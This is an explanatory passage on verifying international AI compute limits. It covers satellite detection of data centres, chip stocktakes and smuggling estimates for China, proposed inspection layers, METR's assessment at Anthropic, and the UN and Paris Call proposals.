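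A partial pause mostly changes what the chips are used for. The same chips could still be running, so a satellite might detect no difference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking a slowdown with company logs of the chip-hours each job used. In their example, the share of compute that goes to making models more capable falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They think a company under pressure could cheat on the basic version of their scheme, but that extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how a company divides its compute, which outsiders can't measure themselves.

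### Could outsiders have checked Kaplan's figure?

Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models below 10^26 FLOP and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

In the same online discussion, another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, says he had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's statement, he thought 25,000 was more likely. He had based his guess partly on the price of using the models and on assumptions about the chips, and several combinations of assumptions fitted the same price.

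Heat and power measurements would not have corrected the error. Suppose a checker knew that Anthropic had trained a model at a site the size of Omaha, and that the site had been busy for 60 days. The site could have done about 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training in that time, but it might also have been serving customers or running experiments. The checker therefore could not disprove a claim by the company that the run had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The checker could have confirmed that claim only if the site had been too small, or busy too briefly, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

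Anthropic had reasons both to publish the figure and to keep it secret. A low figure makes the company look good because it suggests that Anthropic gets more out of each chip than its rivals. But *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports McCandlish as saying that publishing it would also help competitors. He also said that Anthropic had supported a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, although it expected the change to affect its own models more than most other developers'.

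If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a site's capacity would be even weaker evidence of whether it had broken the rule, because the Omaha site could complete a run of that size in about 35 hours.

### When smaller runs are enough

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that these improvements amount to about a factor of six per year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need much less in two years:

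10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

About 2,800 H100s could do that much work in 29 days. They would draw about 4 megawatts at the original Memphis site's power per chip. Even without any improvement in chips, that is well below the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect.

The factor of six may be too high for small hidden runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A state that kept its runs small to avoid detection might miss some of this progress.

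The most capable models may still need large training runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. If he is right, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would hold back models better than Fable 5.0, at least until training methods improved again.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers base their limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss tracks a model's abilities more directly than compute does, but a checker can learn it only from the developer or by testing the model.

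## Can chip production be checked from outside the factory?

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and every hidden data centre needs chips from one of them. If a checker knew how many chips a state had obtained, any chips missing from its declared data centres would point to undeclared sites. Photographs of chip factories can't show that number. Trade records and company accounts allow a better estimate, but the range for China's stock is still more than a million H100-equivalents wide.

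Scher and Thiergart would track chips and also search for secret data centres, but they expect the tracking to be more reliable, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow while hidden sites can be small and scattered.

### The chip balance

The calculation works like a stocktake:

chips made − exported − retired − declared = unaccounted for

If the country also buys chips abroad, the checker has to add its imports to the chips made, including any that smugglers brought in.

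Suppose a state has made 2 million H100-equivalents. It has exported 100,000 and retired 200,000, and it declares 1.7 million:

2,000,000 − 100,000 − 200,000 − 1,700,000 = 0

If the checker estimates production at 2 million H100-equivalents but the factories really made 5 per cent more, 100,000 are missing even though everything seems to be in order. That is enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the checker would have to know production to within half a per cent.

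The number of retired chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so a chip sold in 2022 may no longer be running. A state could report working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken chips so they can certify that the chips were destroyed.

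Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million chips worldwide and trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is high, since a million H100s in one place could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

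Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI assigns Nvidia's chips to owners partly from Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and those statements don't include the chips' locations.

### What a chip factory looks like from above

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon wafers, which are cut into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant joins one or more dies with memory to make a finished chip. An advanced fab is a very large building with a high-capacity electricity supply and its own water treatment, so analysts can usually follow its construction from above.

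It is harder to tell what a fab makes. The Financial Times published satellite images of new fabs in Shenzhen's Guanlan district and linked the fabs to the Chinese technology company Huawei. TrendForce, a market research firm, says the images show two of the plants taking shape quickly after construction began in 2022. But the newspaper also relied on visits to the area and people familiar with the sites, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*.

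However, Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that a plant the newspaper had identified as Huawei's probably belonged to SwaySure, which focuses on memory. A checker who mistook a memory plant for a processor plant would overestimate how many AI chips the country could make.

Neighbouring fabs may also share work. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two buildings joined by a bridge, both owned by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The United States restricts sales of equipment to one building but not the other. An automatic track can carry wafers across the bridge, and a photograph can show the bridge but not the wafers.

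Electricity and water use would give a rough idea of how busy a fab is, but not of what it makes. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC uses the same family of processes for phone chips and AI chips. Watching deliveries would not help much either. If a packaged chip and its tray take up 100 cubic centimetres, 100,000 of them fill 10 cubic metres, a small part of one lorry. Soviet bombers were easier to count because they ended up on airfields.

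### The share of chips that work

Many dies have defects, and the yield is the share that work. To estimate a fab's output, an analyst needs the yield as well as the number of wafers:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two main dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. About 140 such dies fit on a standard wafer 300 millimetres across. TrendForce reports estimated yields of around 20 per cent for SMIC's newer processes. A fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month would then make:

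10,000 × 140 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 140,000 chips a month

This ignores losses in packaging. If the yield rose to 50 per cent, the same fab would make 350,000 chips a month from the same number of wafers, and nothing outside the building would need to change. Over a year, the difference would be about 2.5 million chips. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the computing speed of an H100, so the checker's annual estimate could be wrong by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

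Wafer capacity therefore gives only a loose upper limit on chip output. SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. By the calculation above, a sixth of that capacity could produce 1.7 million Ascend 950s a year, even at a 20 per cent yield. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026.

Activity at a fab may also be a poor guide to how many chips are finished that month. Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to go from wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to estimates Tom's Hardware attributes to JP Morgan. Huawei also stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies by getting around export controls, The Decoder reports. It could keep turning these into finished chips even if every fab in China were idle.

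### Machines and memory

A checker can learn more from the few companies that supply chipmakers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. China has no access to them, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. SMIC nevertheless makes AI chips with older machines, so a checker can use ASML's sales records to help judge how advanced a country's chips can be, but not to rule out that it makes AI chips.

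Purchases of other equipment reveal plans to expand. Patel and colleagues estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. But a buyer can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab. This evidence will also weaken as China makes more of its own equipment. According to Tsai and Li, one SwaySure fab reportedly uses only Chinese machines.

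Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult for a state to build the whole chip supply chain in secret, and that international rules backed by whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect an attempt. An undeclared production line inside a known fab seems a more likely way to cheat.

Memory supply can give a tighter limit on chip production than wafer supply. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this memory and advanced packaging, rather than the main dies, held back AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia buys its high-bandwidth memory only from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In China, CXMT and the smaller XMC are only starting to make it in quantity.

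Epoch AI used memory supplies to estimate how many chips Huawei will make in 2026.

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other types of memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
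| Total | 1,500,000 |

Someone who counted only Chinese high-bandwidth memory would have found less than a sixth of the total. Huawei got around the shortage by designing a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory, and this version makes up half of its expected output.

The figure for smuggled memory comes from the monthly revenue published by two distributors of Samsung memory, which allegedly sell it to China illegally. Epoch AI treated revenue above the usual level as proceeds from smuggling and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The researchers call the result highly speculative. Revenue can also rise because of lawful sales or higher memory prices.

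### Counting chips from sales

Analysts can estimate how many chips a company has sold by dividing its revenue from them by their average price. Nvidia's chief executive, for example, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That works out to an average of $25,000 per chip.

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with figures from the companies. The Nvidia figures run to October 2025 and leave out China.

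| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted its prices partly to fit Nvidia's statement. For Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, the error is 460,000 chips. Each has more than twice the computing speed of an H100, so the estimate missed about a million H100-equivalents even though Nvidia publishes detailed accounts.

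For Trainium2, Epoch AI used images of data centres and Amazon's statements to estimate how many of the chips were at two large sites. It then had to guess what share of Amazon's total those sites held. Images of known sites are a poor guide to total production when nobody knows how many chips are elsewhere.

### How many AI chips does China make?

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely with Chinese parts. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, equivalent in computing capacity to 530,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100s. That range seems narrow given how far the other estimates differ.

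Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce, measured in H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei would reach only 6 per cent.

Reports can also differ because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies already in stock. Huawei's main AI chips contain two dies each, so the plan would yield only about 800,000 of these chips, even though the number of dies looks close to Epoch AI's figure.

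The evidence is better for Cambricon, a smaller, publicly traded Chinese company. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips in 2025. After subtracting small chips for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 were its main AI chip. No satellite image could give such an exact number, but a government that wanted to hide production could order the company to stop publishing it.

### Smuggled chips

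Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need. Smugglers evade this check by sending chips through other countries. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors said that 400 Nvidia chips had gone to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct such routes afterwards, as C4ADS (2026) did by combining trade data from South-East Asia with company records and Chinese government documents.

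Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains that its researchers combined two estimates to get their range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

One estimate of chip smuggling to China starts with alleged diversions from lawful supply chains totalling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. They assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling. If 150,000 H100-equivalents reached China in the known cases, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 190,000 at 80 per cent.

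Two of the alleged cases account for nearly nine tenths of the computing capacity involved in all of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and is a small example of a chip balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips doesn't by itself show that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

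The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how many chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. An earlier search by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable.

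The method based on alleged cases gives a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on sellers gives 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both probably count some of the same chips. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely that a chip balance for China is very imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.5 million, the declaration could be complete or could omit as many as 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000 each.

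## What would have to be added to remote sensing?

Satellites can find large data centres, and trade records give a rough idea of how many chips a country has. Neither can show what the chips have computed, so checking a limit on training runs would also require evidence from inside the data centres or from the people who work in them.

### Ten methods and the permission they need

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of checking an AI agreement by whose permission the checker needs.

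Five of the ten verification methods need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need the state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers' offices. The last two need chipmakers to cooperate by building chips that report their location or give a warning when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.

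Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory and read logs of what the chips had done. They could count the lithography machines at a chip factory to work out the most chips it could have made. They could review code and interview staff at a developer's offices. An agreement could also allow inspections at short notice when one side suspects a breach, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

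Wasil and colleagues also list ways to cheat. A state could pump a data centre's heat into a large body of water, put the data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or doctor the logs before inspectors arrived. Their nearest precedent for chips that report forbidden use is a line of Nvidia graphics chips that detected and restricted mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is not very encouraging, because in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that got around the restriction.

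They call the methods that need no permission "a valuable starting point". They expect satellites to detect large AI facilities but not violations in software or determined concealment. They also suggest that a checker could convert a site's total energy use into a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, which is too hopeful because the estimate depends heavily on the type of chip.

### Six layers of verification

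*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives satellites a smaller role, mainly in the search for hidden data centres. Baker and his co-authors say the checker has to confirm that the computing a state declares took place as described and followed the rules, and also establish that the state did no other large-scale computing, at either known or hidden data centres.

The paper proposes six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips for several months.

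| Layer | What it could show that a satellite cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Which programs each chip ran | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips match the declared work | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Sensors beside the chips, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs add up to all the computing done | Needs separate, secure computers to repeat some of the work |
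| Whistleblower programmes | Sites or training runs that staff know about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Plans and messages that spies, hackers or eavesdroppers obtain | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to these layers. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that using several would protect against the failure of one. If each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the chances were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). But strict secrecy might defeat whistleblowers, interviews and spies all at once. If those three always failed together, they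 would count as one layer, and the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6 per cent (0.5⁴).

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. According to the paper, states could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make much more progress. Anyone who had to start checking now would therefore depend on satellites, informers and spies, much as American analysts in 1961 depended on CORONA's photographs and Penkovsky's reports.

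### Should checking start outside or inside?

The best argument for starting with remote sensing is that states can do it now. Several governments already have the satellites and decades of experience using them, and nobody has to redesign a chip or reveal a trade secret. A state also can't end it by withdrawing consent. American satellites kept photographing Russia's silos after Russia stopped New START inspections.

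There is some historical support too, since the first limits on American and Soviet missiles relied on satellites. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI that states could extend quickly once they had the political will.

A limit on training runs applies to what chips compute, which even a much better camera could not show. The negotiators of 1972 avoided this problem by limiting things that satellites could count. An agreement that limits training runs cannot rely on satellite counts, so it has to get its evidence from inspections, records or devices on the chips.

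Supporters of both approaches can agree that satellites are useful but can't measure a training run. They disagree about what to do until methods that work inside data centres are ready. One option is to limit something visible now, such as the number of large sites or the megawatts of cooling, and add stricter rules later. Critics can reply that a limit on cooling would weaken as chips improved, and that it might reassure governments while dangerous training continued.

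The stricter rules could take a long time to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union took 15 years to get from the 1972 agreements to the inspections of the 1987 treaty. An AI agreement would have to be negotiated much faster because computing capacity is growing quickly.

Satellites would still be necessary even with inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older system concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. An AI agreement that sent inspectors only to declared data centres would have the same weakness.

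### A worked example with four declared sites

Suppose a state declares four data centres, each with 50,000 H100-equivalents, and promises not to carry out any training run above 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, one site would reach that limit in about 58 days, and all four together would reach it in about two weeks.

Analysts can use satellite images to check whether the four sites exist and whether their cooling roughly fits the declared capacity. They can also search the rest of the country for a fifth large site, but this search provides little evidence about sites below about 10 megawatts.

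Thermal images show whether the declared sites are running. The state has not promised to switch anything off, so a warm site is consistent with its declaration. The images would become useful if the state declared one of the four sites idle.

A chip balance tests whether the state has more than the 200,000 H100-equivalents it declared. An inspector can test a site's declared capacity directly by counting the chips there, and can also see what type they are.

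A fast power meter can test whether a site is doing large-scale training, but not whether a run has passed the ceiling.

None of this tests the ceiling itself. In a year, the four sites could do:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The year's computing is 25 times the ceiling, so a run just over the ceiling would use only about 4 per cent of it. To rule out such a run, a checker would need records that account for more than 96 per cent of the computing. Even the roughly 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with company logs might be too large. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be unexplained, enough to hide a run above the ceiling.

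Logs can also be false, so the checker would have to test them. Under the sensor-based layer, the state would hand over the code and data for a sample of its declared jobs, and secure computers trusted by both sides would rerun them. If the results matched, the jobs were probably real. Suppose the state divided its records into 10,000 equal pieces and invented 4 per cent of them to hide a forbidden run. Rerunning 100 pieces chosen at random would expose at least one fake about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). Those reruns would occupy about 2,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

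A cleverer state would exaggerate how long its real jobs took. If it recorded a 96-hour job as taking 100 hours, the results would still match, and the hours it gained across all four sites would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP over the year. To catch this, the checker would have to know to within 4 per cent how fast each job should have run. Honest operators' speeds might differ by more than that because of broken chips and slow networks. Baker and his co-authors list estimating the best achievable utilisation as a problem that researchers still have to solve.

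An employee could reveal a breach of any part of the declaration, including a fifth site or a forbidden run. But silence from employees would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know how many could have spoken safely.

### Cooperation without inspectors

A state that refused to admit inspectors could still make itself easier to observe. Wasil and colleagues suggest that remote sensing of data centres would be more effective if states promised, as in START, to exchange data and not to interfere with satellites.

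The state could start by filing a plan of each data centre, with its location, outline, cooling equipment, grid connection and types of chip. Satellites could confirm most of this, but not the types of chip. Locations may be sensitive, but Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A complete list would also make violations easier to prove, because if analysts found a large data centre that was not on it, the state would have broken the agreement whatever the chips were doing.

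Advance notice of construction would keep the list up to date. The agreement might require a state to report a new data centre six months before clearing the land. Analysts could then follow the work from the beginning and focus on large unreported buildings. If they could not tell what a building was, they could ask the state. The agreement could treat a refusal to answer as a breach of procedure, which would let the checker act without first proving that the building held chips.

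Shared electricity readings would help check claims about whether a site was in use. Hourly readings would be enough to check a shutdown, but not to detect training. Because the state might send false readings, the checker could choose a time and ask the operator to switch off one hall while a thermal satellite passed over. The reading should drop and the hall's cooling equipment should cool. This would show that the meter was connected to the hall that day, but the operator could still tamper with it afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on nuclear material to reveal tampering, but its inspectors have to visit to examine them.

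The state could also agree to leave its cooling equipment uncovered, much as the 1972 agreements banned deliberate concealment. None of these steps would show how large a training run had been.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a recent example of what outsiders can learn with a company's permission. It examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, which no one could have determined by satellite. It did not check compliance with a treaty limit.

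According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outsider could not have ruled out that cause from the size of Anthropic's data centres.

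Access also showed that Anthropic's public account was incomplete. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

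The public could not check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in training methods. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though they still have to trust METR's judgement. Most members of Congress knew less than that about the U-2 photographs behind the CIA's bomber figures.

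Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. That check would have come closest to verifying a claim about compute. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A treaty could reduce both problems by giving inspectors a right to see certain records, so they would not depend on the goodwill of the company or state they were checking.

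### The UN and Paris proposals

In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Speaking in Barbados, he called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He suggested they might begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

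Two weeks earlier, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes progress on verification as urgent, but the developers promise only to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

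The Paris Call does not require anyone to declare data centres, chips, electricity use or the size of training runs. Independent evaluators could test a model that a developer showed them, but they would not learn about one trained in secret. The promise most relevant to secret training is that the governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, one of the six layers that Baker and his co-authors propose. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the promise does not cover the two governments whose rivalry makes verification hardest.
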